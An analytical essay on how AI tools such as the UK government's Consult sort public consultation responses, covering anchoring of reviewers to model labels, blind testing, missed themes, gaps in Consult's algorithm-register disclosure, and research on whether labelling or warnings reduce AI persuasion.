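The department concluded that the tool performed comparably to human experts, but its evidence better supports a comparison with crowd workers, who coded eight of the ten questions. Across all ten, the average kappa was 0.56 between the tool and people, and 0.52 between people. On a transport strategy question coded by the department's own researchers, the researchers agreed with each other at 0.77 and the tool agreed with them at only 0.60. That comparison used just 50 responses, so it is inconclusive, but it is a reason to report who the human coders were.

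### The pensions evaluation

In the largest of these tests, 125 reviewers checked Consult's labels on 87,738 responses to the disability benefits consultation. In the first phase, two people separately reviewed each of 17,000 responses. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes, and in the second phase one person reviewed each of the remaining 70,738 responses.

The Incubator for AI reports an F1 score of 0.816 between Consult and a reviewer, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. Reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers gave identical labels for 65%. The two F1 scores come from different phases, so the theme lists may have differed. More importantly, every reviewer saw Consult's labels first.

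That design favors the model even if nobody accepts its labels uncritically. Suppose a model labels 100 responses and two reviewers each correct 20 of them. They make the same correction on five responses, and the rest of their corrections don't overlap. The model matches each reviewer on 80 responses, but the reviewers match each other on only 70: the 65 neither changed and the five both changed in the same way. In this example, the model would score higher unless at least half of each reviewer's corrections were identical to the other's. So Consult's higher score doesn't show that it codes as well as a person working from scratch.

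DSIT's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports a similar result for the water review, with F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 between Consult and two groups of reviewers, and 0.74 between the groups. This result has the same weakness if the reviewers also started from Consult's labels.

The pensions reviewers did more than approve Consult's labels, adding themes 19,047 times and removing them 6,498 times. This suggests that Consult missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones. The reviewers spent a median of 19 seconds per response, though many responses were short and they spent longer on long ones. That is enough time to read a few sentences and notice a clearly wrong label, but it leaves less time to go through the whole list of themes and notice a missing one.

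Consult did much worse at first on responses from the campaigning platform that had surveyed its own members. In the first phase, its F1 was about 0.46 against one set of reviewers and 0.42 against the other, slightly below the reviewers' score of about 0.48 against each other. This comparison is fairer than the one between the two headline figures because all three scores come from the same phase. In the second phase, with one reviewer per response, Consult's F1 rose to about 0.86.

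The Incubator for AI found these results encouraging but doesn't explain why the score nearly doubled. The themes may have improved, or reviewers may have accepted more of the labels. An organizer whose score rises this much should publish both figures, say what changed between the phases, and have someone code a fresh sample blind.

In the earlier Scottish evaluation, on the regulation of cosmetic procedures, six officials divided the responses among themselves and again started from Consult's labels. They left the labels unchanged for 60% of responses, and the F1 was 0.76. The later rise to 0.816 isn't good evidence that Consult improved, because the subject, the themes and the reviewers were all different.

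### Does seeing the model's labels inflate agreement?

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. Two experiments have tested its effect on labelling text by having people do the task with and without a model's suggestions.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination. Five crowd workers labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. GPT-4's labels had an F1 score of 0.47 when compared with those of workers who saw no suggestions. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 when compared with those of other workers who had seen them as suggestions. Workers followed most of the suggestions even when told that they came from AI.

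The suggestions also changed the findings. Unassisted workers found four excerpts in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data, while workers who saw the suggestions found 19. A health department would have treated this motive as rare if it used the unassisted labels, but ranked it joint second among personal motives if it used the assisted ones.

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's labels can also influence people who know the subject, though such officials may be harder to influence than crowd workers. In the study, four policy experts labeled interviews about AI policy in India. Their average agreement with GPT-4 was 0.44 on the kappa scale when they worked alone and 0.72 when they saw its labels. They also worked more than twice as fast with the labels, which is why organizers want to use them. Agreement rose for all four experts,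 but four is too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

Some of the extra agreement may come from better coding, since a suggestion can help a tired reader notice something they would have missed. Neither experiment can separate this from undue influence. Even so, a non-blind score probably overstates how well a model would match independent coders, and the New York result suggests that the difference can be large.

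The remedy is to have some people code a random sample before anyone shows them the model's output. They can then compare their labels with the model's and discuss the differences. If 400 submissions take a minute each, one coder needs less than seven hours, and a second coder gives the organizer a human baseline on the same submissions. Officials can still correct the model's labels on the rest. The report could then say:

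> Two analysts coded 400 randomly chosen submissions without seeing the model's labels. The model's F1 score was 0.71 against one analyst and 0.74 against the other, compared with 0.78 between the two analysts. Officials later reviewed 2,000 more submissions with the labels visible and changed 22%.

### Repeat runs and second models

Repeat runs show only whether a model gives a stable answer. A model's confidence is no substitute for testing. The Department for Transport hoped to use its model's probabilities to flag doubtful labels, but the model gave a probability close to 100% for every label tested, including those that reviewers thought were wrong.

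The department instead gives its officials a 95% confidence interval for each theme's share. It calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing new samples from the labeled responses, so the interval reflects how the share might vary with a different set of respondents, but not the model's labeling errors. If a model wrongly applied "noise" to 2,000 of 20,000 submissions, the interval would be narrow and centered on the wrong figure. An organizer that publishes such intervals should say that they don't account for labeling errors.

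Using a second provider's model is a better test of whether the first model shaped the result, and organizers have begun to try several models. Victoria University of Wellington's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes a trial of three language models on public consultations with three New Zealand ministries.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. In the New York experiment, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama had an F1 score of 0.62 against each other, but neither scored above 0.47 against unassisted people. The two models shared interpretations of the text that the people didn't. Two models that agree may therefore both be wrong, but disagreement between them is a reliable sign that a finding depends on which model was used.

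The second model also has to work without seeing the earlier labels. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested models that grade other models' work and found that they are prone to anchoring too. On a set of industry data, showing the grader a wrong earlier label prevented 48% of the corrections it would otherwise have made and turned about 10% of its correct judgments into errors. Asking a second model to "check these labels" would therefore be a much weaker test than asking it to label the submissions afresh.

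### Reporting a range

When models or coders disagree, the report should show by how much. In the Scottish evaluation, Consult ranked theme A first on one question, with 318 responses, and theme B second, with 277. After officials corrected the labels, B had 329 and A had 250. The Incubator for AI describes such differences as minimal, since no theme on that question moved more than one place. That is fair for most of the list, but the corrections changed the top theme, and so would have changed what a report gave as the public's main concern.

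The table below shows how an organizer could report such a case. It gives invented results for the rail line consultation, with each theme's rank in brackets. Both models used the same theme list and prompts.

| Theme | Larkfield's model, all 20,000 submissions | Second provider's model, all 20,000 | Blind human coders, random 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 31% (1) | 26% (2) | 30% (1) |
| Cost | 28% (2) | 30% (1) | 29% (2) |
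| Loss of farmland | 17% (3) | 16% (3) | 18% (3) |
| Station access | 9% (4) | 5% (5) | 13% (4) |
| Construction traffic | 6% (5) | 8% (4) | 7% (5) |

The report should then carry a sentence like this in its main text, next to the finding:

> Noise and cost were the two most common concerns, each raised in roughly 26% to 31% of submissions. Their order depended on which model we used, so we do not rank them.

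The human coders' figures don't settle the order of noise and cost either, because with a sample of 400, sampling error alone could move each figure by four or five percentage points. Their figure for station access is more useful. Its sampling error is about three points, so the true share is probably at least 10%, above both models' figures. The report should add that both models probably undercounted this concern, and officials should read more of the submissions about stations to find out why.

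The range in the table covers only the models the organizer tried, so it isn't a confidence interval. The organizer can add columns for reworded prompts and repeat runs, or give the lowest and highest figures from all the runs. If a finding stays the same throughout, as "loss of farmland was third" does here, the report can state it without qualification.

### Searching for missed views

Comparing labels doesn't reveal points that are missing from the theme list, so the organizer has to look for them separately. The Department for Transport gives its officials a calculator for deciding how many responses to read. If there are 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, and each theme appears in at least 5% of the responses, reading 120 responses chosen at random gives about a 95% chance of seeing every theme at least once.

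That sample would miss most rare points. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 rail submissions mention that the route crosses an unmarked burial ground. A random sample of 120 has about an 11% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, officials would need to read a random sample of about 2,800.

Rare points can still matter to experts. The experts in Choi and colleagues' study agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4 had missed five of them, including policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping even though it took up only about 6% or 7% of the text. Seeing the model's list also seems to have discouraged experts from looking further. The two who had it ended up with 12 topics between them, mostly by merging or deleting the model's, while the two who worked without it had 27.

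A targeted search is more efficient than a larger random sample. Officials can start with the responses to which the model gave no theme. In Scotland, reviewers used the label "Other", meaning a reason not on the list, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No reason given" because they thought the person had given one.

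Some of those "Other" labels were mistakes or a way to record general opposition. Reviewers also realized later that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original long list, and that people had removed them when shortening it. The organizer should therefore search the deleted themes as well.

Another method is to plant test submissions in a copy of the data. Someone outside the analysis team writes ten that mention the burial ground in different ways, some in the middle of a long complaint about noise. If the point doesn't appear in the themes or the summary, the analysis would probably have missed real submissions like these. The organizer should report how many points it planted and how many appeared in the results, and keep the test submissions out of the real count.

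### Errors that vary with the speaker

Random errors tend to even out in a large consultation, but errors that fall more heavily on one group don't, and can make that group appear to hold different views.

In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023; journal version 2025), Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao had ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models apply 19 labels to interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their children. They then compared the results with those of trained sociologists. For many of the labels, the models' errors varied with characteristics such as the speaker's refugee status, sex or education.

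This changed some conclusions. With the sociologists' labels, refugees were more likely than hosts to express low educational ambitions for their children. With ChatGPT's labels, the estimated difference was in the opposite direction and not significant. ChatGPT's labels also made secular hopes look about three times as common as religious ones, compared with about 1.2 times in the sociologists' labels.

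These models are very old, and they worked from machine translations of interviews on an unfamiliar subject, so current models may do much better on an ordinary consultation. The two British departments that tested whether errors differed between groups of respondents found little sign that they did. Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who didn't. The Department for Transport found no consistent differences by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or language in 3,612 responses.

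Both tests have gaps. Reviewers in the benefits consultation had seen Consult's labels, and this could have hidden differences between groups. The transport test was blind, but its respondents came from an online research panel. Only seven had no formal qualifications and only 11 were 70 or older, too few for the department to test those groups. The test also checked only theme mapping, so it wouldn't have detected a group's concerns missing from the theme list.

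Two groups can also have equal F1 scores but opposite errors. In the pensions annex's example, the reviewer marked A and C, the model marked only A, and F1 was 0.67. F1 would also be 0.67 if the reviewer had marked only A and the model A and C. Suppose the first error is common for disabled respondents and the second for everyone else. Both groups get the same score, but the report understates how many disabled people raised theme C and overstates how many others did. Organizers should therefore publish missed and wrongly added labels separately for each group, at least for the themes on which the report compares groups.

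### When people and the model make the same mistake

Even a high score on a blind test shows only that the model and the coders coded the responses in the same way, and both may be wrong. In the benefits consultation, a model and an official who drives to work might both put the complaint about the last bus under "availability of jobs". Their codes would match, but the report would leave out the lack of evening buses.

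At least one of the blind coders should come from outside the department that wrote the proposal, preferably with experience of the subject, because the department's own coders are especially likely to share its assumptions. The organizer can also ask a random sample of respondents whether the themes assigned to their answers are right and what is missing. Respondents know what they meant, so their corrections could reveal errors that comparing the model's coding with officials' coding would miss. Some would disagree for tactical reasons, however, and the people who reply may not be typical.

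## Checking a real disclosure: the UK government's Consult tool

Someone who answered the UK's disability benefits consultation in 2025 might want to know which model sorted her answers and whether it missed any. She could start with the tool's entry in the government's algorithm register, DSIT's *Consult*, published on 14 May 2025. There appears to be no later version, as the page's update history still listed only that date on 7 May 2026.

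### What the entry discloses

The entry explains the process well. The model generates, merges, rewords and assigns themes, and gives a reason for each theme it assigns. It also adds background to each consultation question and classifies each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. DSIT names the model as GPT-4o and the host as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, confirms that the model was not fine-tuned, and points readers to the open code.

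DSIT also warns that the model could amplify biases on subjects such as race and gender, that nobody can fully explain its decisions, and that it may misunderstand specialist terms. It acknowledges unresolved legal concerns about using AI when all responses need to be "appropriately read and considered".

The rewording step removes evaluative wording to produce a neutral list of topics. If an angry complaint became a mild theme, Consult's own prompts could be responsible, rather than OpenAI's training. Yet the most common theme on one question in the benefits consultation was "Stop Benefit Cuts", which takes a stance. Officials may have restored the stance when they edited the list, or the developers may have changed the prompts, but the published documents don't show which.

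DSIT deserves credit for publishing an unflattering test result. In November 2024, two policy advisers each labeled 200 responses to each of three questions from a past consultation, and a senior adviser decided the correct answers. Consult agreed with the senior adviser on themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers. DSIT concludes that Consult did worse than one adviser but comparably to the other, although Consult scored at least eight points below both. With 600 responses, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. DSIT adds that the measure gives no credit for partly correct answers, but that lowered the advisers' scores too.

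### Where the entry falls short

DSIT entered "2024-02-01 - API Version" in the model version field, which identifies the interface, not the model. The date can't refer to any version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI didn't release GPT-4o until May 2024. Readers therefore can't tell which version of GPT-4o Consult used.

DSIT answered "No" to the question about external suppliers. It may have meant that no contractor helped to build the tool, but OpenAI trained the model and Microsoft hosts it. DSIT says its applications and databases are in an Amazon data center in London, but it doesn't give a location for the Azure service that runs the model.

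The entry doesn't mention a content filter, although Azure applies one by default. DSIT explains that the software waits and retries when it has sent requests too quickly, and checks whether the model's output has the right structure. That check should catch many refusals, but DSIT doesn't say what happens to a response that fails every time, or how many failures there were. It reports that Consult made no "procedural errors" in the 2024 test, whereas the advisers made 29 in 1,200 responses, such as skipping a response. But the test covered only three questions from one past consultation, so it is a poor guide to how a filter would treat accounts of suicidal thoughts.

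DSIT is inconsistent about what happens to submissions before the model receives them. In one field, it says the only pre-processing is putting the data in the right format. In another, it lists "pre-processing data carefully at input" among its safeguards against bias. A reader can't tell whether that safeguard involves removing anything.

The entry also omits OpenAI's usage policy and model specification. The closest document it links to is the GPT-4o system card, in the model architecture field.

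The register entry's description of Consult's status was already out of date when DSIT published it. DSIT classed the tool as "pre-deployment", with a limited number of test users, and the entry covers only the older test. On the same day, DSIT's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025) announced that the Scottish Government had already used Consult on a live consultation with more than 2,000 responses. DSIT published the Incubator for AI's evaluation of that consultation, dated 20 March 2025, alongside the announcement.

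DSIT could have chosen a better label, since the register's search page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, also has categories for pilots and betas. In its defense, the tool was still on trial, and Scottish officials had checked every response. But DSIT announced that Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials manually reviewing each response. The entry leaves out this change, which respondents would probably care about more than the label.

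The entry has become less accurate since then. It describes only historic and synthetic data, but departments have now used Consult on dozens of live consultations. It also names GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Either Consult has moved to a newer model and the entry names the wrong one, or departments are relying on a model that newer ones have long overtaken. The register's rules don't clearly require an update in either case. In the month DSIT published the entry, the Government Digital Service released a new template that more clearly separates data for developing a tool from data from its live use. DSIT could use it to add the live consultations.

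### The benefits consultation

The Department for Work and Pensions' consultation report explains how officials used Consult but doesn't name the model or its version, or give the prompts. The Incubator for AI's evaluation, published with the report, refers only to "Large Language Models".

The report directs readers to the AI.GOV.UK website for more about the tool. In September 2026, the Incubator for AI's page on Consult didn't name a model either. Our respondent would have to find the register entry herself, then assume that the model listed in May 2025 was still in use when the department analyzed her answers. The evaluation links to the open code, which contains the general prompts, but doesn't identify the release.

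She could learn more by comparing the report with the evaluation. The Department for Work and Pensions writes that each response was "individually reviewed" to identify its themes, which readers could easily take to mean that a person read every answer. The report's totals for the 17 questions add up to 129,652 answers. According to the Incubator for AI, reviewers checked 87,738 answers in the main evaluation and another 3,400 after the consultation closed. They therefore checked at most 91,138 answers, or about 70%. For Question 2, on support for people who would lose their benefit, they checked at most 6,200 of 12,526. Officials may have read more answers on the dashboard, but the two documents don't show how many.

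The documents also differ on when the themes were drawn up. The department says the list came from a review of all responses. The Incubator for AI says the department had to start generating themes before the consultation closed, which created a risk that they wouldn't represent the later responses. That risk was greater than usual here because the government, according to the department, abandoned its proposed changes to eligibility for the Personal Independence Payment during the consultation, and many responses centered on that benefit.

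After the consultation closed, one reviewer checked Consult's labels on 200 answers per question to test for this problem. The F1 score was 0.849, which the Incubator for AI took as evidence that Consult's output represented the full set of responses. But F1 measures how well Consult applied the existing themes, so it could be high even if the list lacked a theme that became common late in the consultation. The share of answers that reviewers marked "None of the above" would be more informative. The Incubator for AI gives that share for the main evaluation (4.5%) but not for the later check. The department may have regenerated the themes after the consultation closed, which would reconcile the two accounts, but neither document mentions this.

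### Other consultations and the missing transport entry

Other organizers have disclosed their use of AI in varying detail. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* says that an AI tool supported the analysis of free-text comments. The Independent Commission's *Interim summary of responses*, from the water review, describes "a Government Artificial Intelligence (AI)-assisted tool" that helped staff identify key themes. DSIT later added that the review team had also read stakeholders' responses in detail. If "stakeholders" means mainly organizations, individual water customers' responses may not have received the same attention.

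The Department for Transport promised a register entry for its own tool in its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation*, published on 23 December 2025. Nearly a year later, there is no sign of a published entry under the tool's name.

The evaluation partly makes up for this. The Department for Transport explains, for example, that the tool assigns a theme to a response only if most of several models agree. But the department identifies those models only as the "Google Gemini family". A register entry would at least have a field for the model version, although DSIT filled in that field in its own entry without identifying the model.

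### The result of the check

The table combines the register entry, the benefits report and the evaluation.

| Field | Status for the benefits consultation | What the documents give |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done by AI | Answered | Theme generation, theme mapping and a dashboard |
| Provider and host | Partly answered | OpenAI and Azure in the May 2025 entry, without confirmation for this consultation |
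| Model version | Missing | An interface version |
| Dates of use | Partly answered | Theme generation began before the consultation closed on 30 June 2025; no dates for the final analysis |
| Prompts | Partly answered | General prompts in the open code, but not the release or the text added for this consultation |
| Settings | Missing | No temperature or number of runs |
| Provider's policies | Missing | A link to the GPT-4o system card |
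| Content filter and refusals | Missing | No settings or counts |
| Input account | Partly answered | Totals by source and question, with an unexplained gap on Question 2 |
| Themes before and after editing | Partly answered | The ten most common final themes for each question |
| Human review | Partly answered | The number of reviewers and the changes they made, but not how many answers nobody read |
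| Accuracy on these responses | Answered | F1 scores and a description of the tests, in which reviewers saw Consult's labels |
| How to challenge the analysis | Partly answered | An address for comments on the report, but no process for correcting a label |

The two departments probably hold much of the missing information. Under the UK's Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a public body for information it has on record, and the body normally has 20 working days to reply. A central government department can refuse if finding the information would take more than about 24 hours of staff time. A request for specific records is therefore more likely to succeed than a general question about how the AI worked. Our respondent could ask DSIT and the Department for Work and Pensions for:

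1. the full model identifiers in the logs of Consult's work on this consultation, with dates
2. the release of the ThemeFinder code, any changes to it, and the prompts as sent, with respondents' answers removed
3. the settings of Azure's content filter for inputs and outputs
4. for each question, the number of answers uploaded, the number with a valid result, and the number that failed, by type of error
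5. the first and final lists of themes, with dates and any record of the edits
6. the total used to calculate the percentages for Question 2
7. the data protection impact assessment for this consultation, which DSIT's entry makes each department responsible for
8. the full report of the November 2024 test

The last request is worth making because the 2024 test may never have been published in full. In the Scottish evaluation, the Incubator for AI mentions an unpublished earlier study in which two reviewers chose identical themes 62% of the time. DSIT's entry gives the same figure for the two advisers in the 2024 test, so the unpublished study is probably that test.

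The departments might withhold some of this to protect commercial secrets. Secrecy would be a weak reason to withhold the prompts, since the general ones are already public, and a weaker one to withhold a count of failed answers. They might also reply that they hold no logs. Our respondent would then know that the departments can't show from their own records which model sorted her answers or whether a filter blocked any of them.

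She could also ask the Department for Transport for its draft register entry. The department can refuse to release information that it already intends to publish, if the delay is reasonable. To rely on that exemption, it would have to confirm that it still plans to publish the entry.

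## Whether disclosure is enough to deal with the influence

Suppose the Department for Work and Pensions answered all of these requests, and its logs showed that a filter had blocked 300 answers about suicidal thoughts. Our respondent would then know part of why one table's figures didn't add up. But the 300 answers would still be missing from the count, and officials might already have drafted the new rules.

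### The case for disclosure

If a disclosure is detailed enough, outsiders can repeat the analysis and dispute it. Canadian journalists did some of this with the published responses on the country's AI strategy, without first having to persuade the ministry that anything was wrong.

Disclosure can also improve an analysis that no outsider ever checks. An official who knows that the department will publish the theme list before and after editing has a reason not to delete an awkward theme. This may be the larger benefit. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied rules that make companies and public bodies publish information such as safety warnings. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) cites their work for the finding that when disclosure helps, it usually does so by changing the behavior of the disclosers rather than the readers.

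Hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurants illustrate the cycle that Fung, Graham and Weil describe. A diner sees a poor grade in the window and eats somewhere else, and the owner notices the lost business and cleans up the kitchen. The diner doesn't need to understand food safety, because she sees the grade when she is choosing where to eat.

Similar pressure could work on vendors. If councils had to publish "our vendor refused to name the model", a rival that named its model would have a selling point. Providers show little sign of this pressure so far, since their average transparency score fell in 2025.

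### Where the cycle breaks in a consultation

The cycle works only if someone reads the disclosure, understands it and can act on it, which usually requires having an alternative. Consultations have trouble meeting each of these conditions.

Disclosures may have few readers. DSIT published Consult's register entry with an interface version where the model version should have been, and a year later the page's history still showed no correction. Either nobody had noticed the error, or those who had could not get it corrected.

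Some uses of AI also leave no text for the public to read. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes a request for the chatbot prompts that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had written as minister. His ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that role. Wildberger had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spent an hour or two a day using them to structure his thoughts. The UK government released seven prompts by its technology secretary at the time but rejected broader requests as "vexatious".

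A minister or adviser may put the official summary of a consultation through a chatbot before making a decision. AlgorithmWatch tested prompts like those officials might write. In one example, the prompt asked for an evidence-based answer, and the team changed only the politician it was for, from the center left to the center right. The chatbot reversed its answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported. Other tests showed no such effect, so the example is a warning that this can happen and doesn't show how often it does. But an organizer could document its own analysis perfectly and not know that someone had later used a chatbot on the summary.

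People can read a disclosure without understanding what it means for the results. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that people can't discount biased advice properly without some idea of how the adviser behaves. A minister who learns only that GPT-4o sorted the responses can't tell whether to adjust the figure for complaints about buses up or down, or by how much. She could do much more with a sentence such as "the model found this complaint in 9% of responses, and people who checked a sample found it in 13%".

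Our respondent also can't go elsewhere, as a diner could go to the restaurant next door, because no rival government is running a consultation on the same benefit. She can complain, or ask a journalist or her member of Parliament to take up the matter, but this helps only if the decision is still open.

Courts can give a disclosure more force. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute told Stokel-Walker that a US judge can strike down a regulation if officials didn't follow the required procedures. A record showing that nobody considered a group's comments could be evidence in a lawsuit. That gives an agency a strong reason to check for lost comments beforehand, but also a reason to keep poor records.

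### Does knowing about the model reduce its influence?

A participant who reads and understands a notice may still change her views under the model's influence. Several experiments have tested this, with conflicting results.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the team randomly labeled each one as the work of an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or left it unlabeled. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The rise differed by only 0.11 points between messages with the AI label and those with no label, and the margin of error makes it unlikely that the AI label removed more than about two of the 9.74 points. About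 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so they hadn't simply ignored it.

Other researchers have found that people think less of messages labeled as AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. But someone can rate an argument poorly and still move toward its conclusion, and Gallegos and colleagues measured that change in views. A label might even make people more receptive. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view when they believed it came from AI.

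A warning about bias tells people more than a label does. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested such a warning in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote a short essay while an assistant suggested how to continue their sentences. In the first experiment, the suggestions favored standardized testing in schools. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that writers' opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Writing with the assistant shifted opinions more than reading the same arguments as a list did.

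The second experiment covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The team told some people about the bias before they wrote and others just afterwards, and neither message reduced the shift. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced.

Warnings did better in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot instructed to change their minds about a political topic. Some first read a short warning that language models can be instructed to persuade and may emphasize one side of an issue. Without the warning, views moved by an average of about eight points out of 100. The warning cut this movement by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take,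 but this made no detectable difference.

*Just the Facts* (2026) found no such protection when an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 9.1 points even when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them. This drop was not detectably smaller than the drop without the announcement. The effect was much weaker only when the AI had to argue without evidence.

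Part of the disagreement may come from the wording. Gallegos and colleagues' label named the author and called it an expert, while Orchinik and Rand's warning described what the model might do. But Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned people about bias, and the warning didn't help. Perhaps people can resist a chatbot more easily when it is clearly separate from them than when its suggestions appear inside their own sentences. The topic may matter too, because a warning gives people little reason to reject good evidence. These explanations are guesses, since no experiment compared all the conditions.

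### Covert persuasion and AI interviewers

In an experiment published in November 2026, open persuasion by a chatbot changed opinions more than covert persuasion did, which seems to reverse the worry about hidden influence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

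The experiment shows that people can know a chatbot is arguing with them and still change their minds. This doesn't mean that secrecy is harmless or that openness makes persuasion stronger. The covert chatbot had to wait for people to mention the policy, while the open conversation was devoted to persuading them, so the amount of argument they heard could explain most of the gap in persuasion.

An AI interviewer in a consultation asks about the proposal directly instead of waiting for the topic to come up, so the reassuring 1-point result may not apply to it. But the chatbots in these experiments had instructions to persuade, which an interviewer normally doesn't have. None of the experiments measured how much a supposedly neutral interviewer with a slight slant would change people's answers.

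Organizers still have reason to be careful. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found in 18,978 conversations that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, even when the humans had prepared and could win £1,000 bonuses. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. Persuasiveness also varied by provider in two experiments with 19,145 people, in which Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

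Given these findings, an organizer can limit an AI interviewer to short questions, stop it from volunteering facts or arguments, and ask people for their opinions on the main proposal before and after the interview. Comparing the answers would show whether opinions had moved in one direction, though some people will change their minds just from thinking about the subject. The notice should name the provider and warn that the interviewer may be slanted. But the warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments left about half of the effect in place, so a warning can't replace the other precautions.

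### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Older research on human advisers suggests that disclosure can make advice worse. In the experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), one person estimated the value of a jar of coins with advice from another who had better information. Estimators earned more for accuracy. In two versions, advisers earned more when the estimate was too high, and in one of these they had to disclose that conflict. The advisers who disclosed it exaggerated more, and their estimators didn't discount the advice enough to compensate, so they earned less than estimators whose advisers had the same conflict but didn't disclose it.

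There are two likely reasons. Some advisers exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say. Others feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning.

Disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice. In a later experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers could win a prize if the other person chose the worse of two lotteries. Among people who received bad advice, 52% followed it when the adviser did not disclose this interest and 81% when the adviser did. People who were told of the interest trusted the advice less, but they felt awkward about rejecting it because that would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when they could choose in private or had time to think.

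Other experimenters have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers face feedback, penalties or strong professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. In one, advisers knew that the right answer lay within a narrow range, and many gave figures outside it. Real advisers can usually claim, often truthfully, that they meant well.

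The lesson applies mainly to the officials who use a model, since the model itself has no conscience for disclosure to ease. An official who has printed "AI-assisted, may contain errors" above a summary might feel less obliged to look for the errors. Nobody seems to have tested this on consultation staff, and an official who cares about her department's reputation might instead check more carefully. The work on penalties does suggest a remedy, however. If blind coders have labeled a sample, the department can't easily claim that a misleading figure was a matter of interpretation, much as the narrow range made such claims harder in the laboratory.

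The experiments also suggest how to present that sample. People gave less weight to conflicted advice when they could compare it with a second opinion, but only if they received both at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A minister should therefore see the blind coders' figures next to the model's in the briefing, labelled by source, because an annex that she reads a week later would probably have little effect.

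### Coding and summaries

People in the persuasion experiments have some chance of resisting the influence, because it acts on their own opinions. When a model sorts submissions, it can distort the figures a minister reads. If it files 200 complaints about the last bus under "availability of jobs", the table won't show that those people complained about buses. Telling the minister that a model did the sorting won't reveal this error, so she can't allow for it.

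The evidence suggests that people who review a model's labels have trouble resisting its influence. Crowd workers in New York followed most of GPT-4's suggested labels even though they knew the suggestions came from AI. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes a simpler task, in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces was mostly happy or mostly sad. After answering, they saw a biased algorithm's answer and could change their own. They switched about 33% of the time when its answer differed from theirs and almost never when it matched.

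People judging faces switched answers after they had committed to their own. Coding a page of text takes much longer, and experienced coders may be more stubborn, but an organizer should still calculate the blind score from the coders' original labels, not from any they change after seeing the model's.

None of these studies includes a comparable test of ministers who read summaries. Researchers could easily run one by giving officials the same summary of a consultation, attaching the results of a blind test to half the copies, and asking everyone how many respondents held each view. If both groups gave the same wrong answer, organizers would know that publishing test results wasn't enough and that they had to correct the summary itself.

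### What looking inside a system can't do

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and society, made a more general case against relying on transparency in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argued that people can see inside a system without understanding it, and can understand it without the power to change it. A large release of documents can also hide what matters, and a system may change before anyone has examined it.

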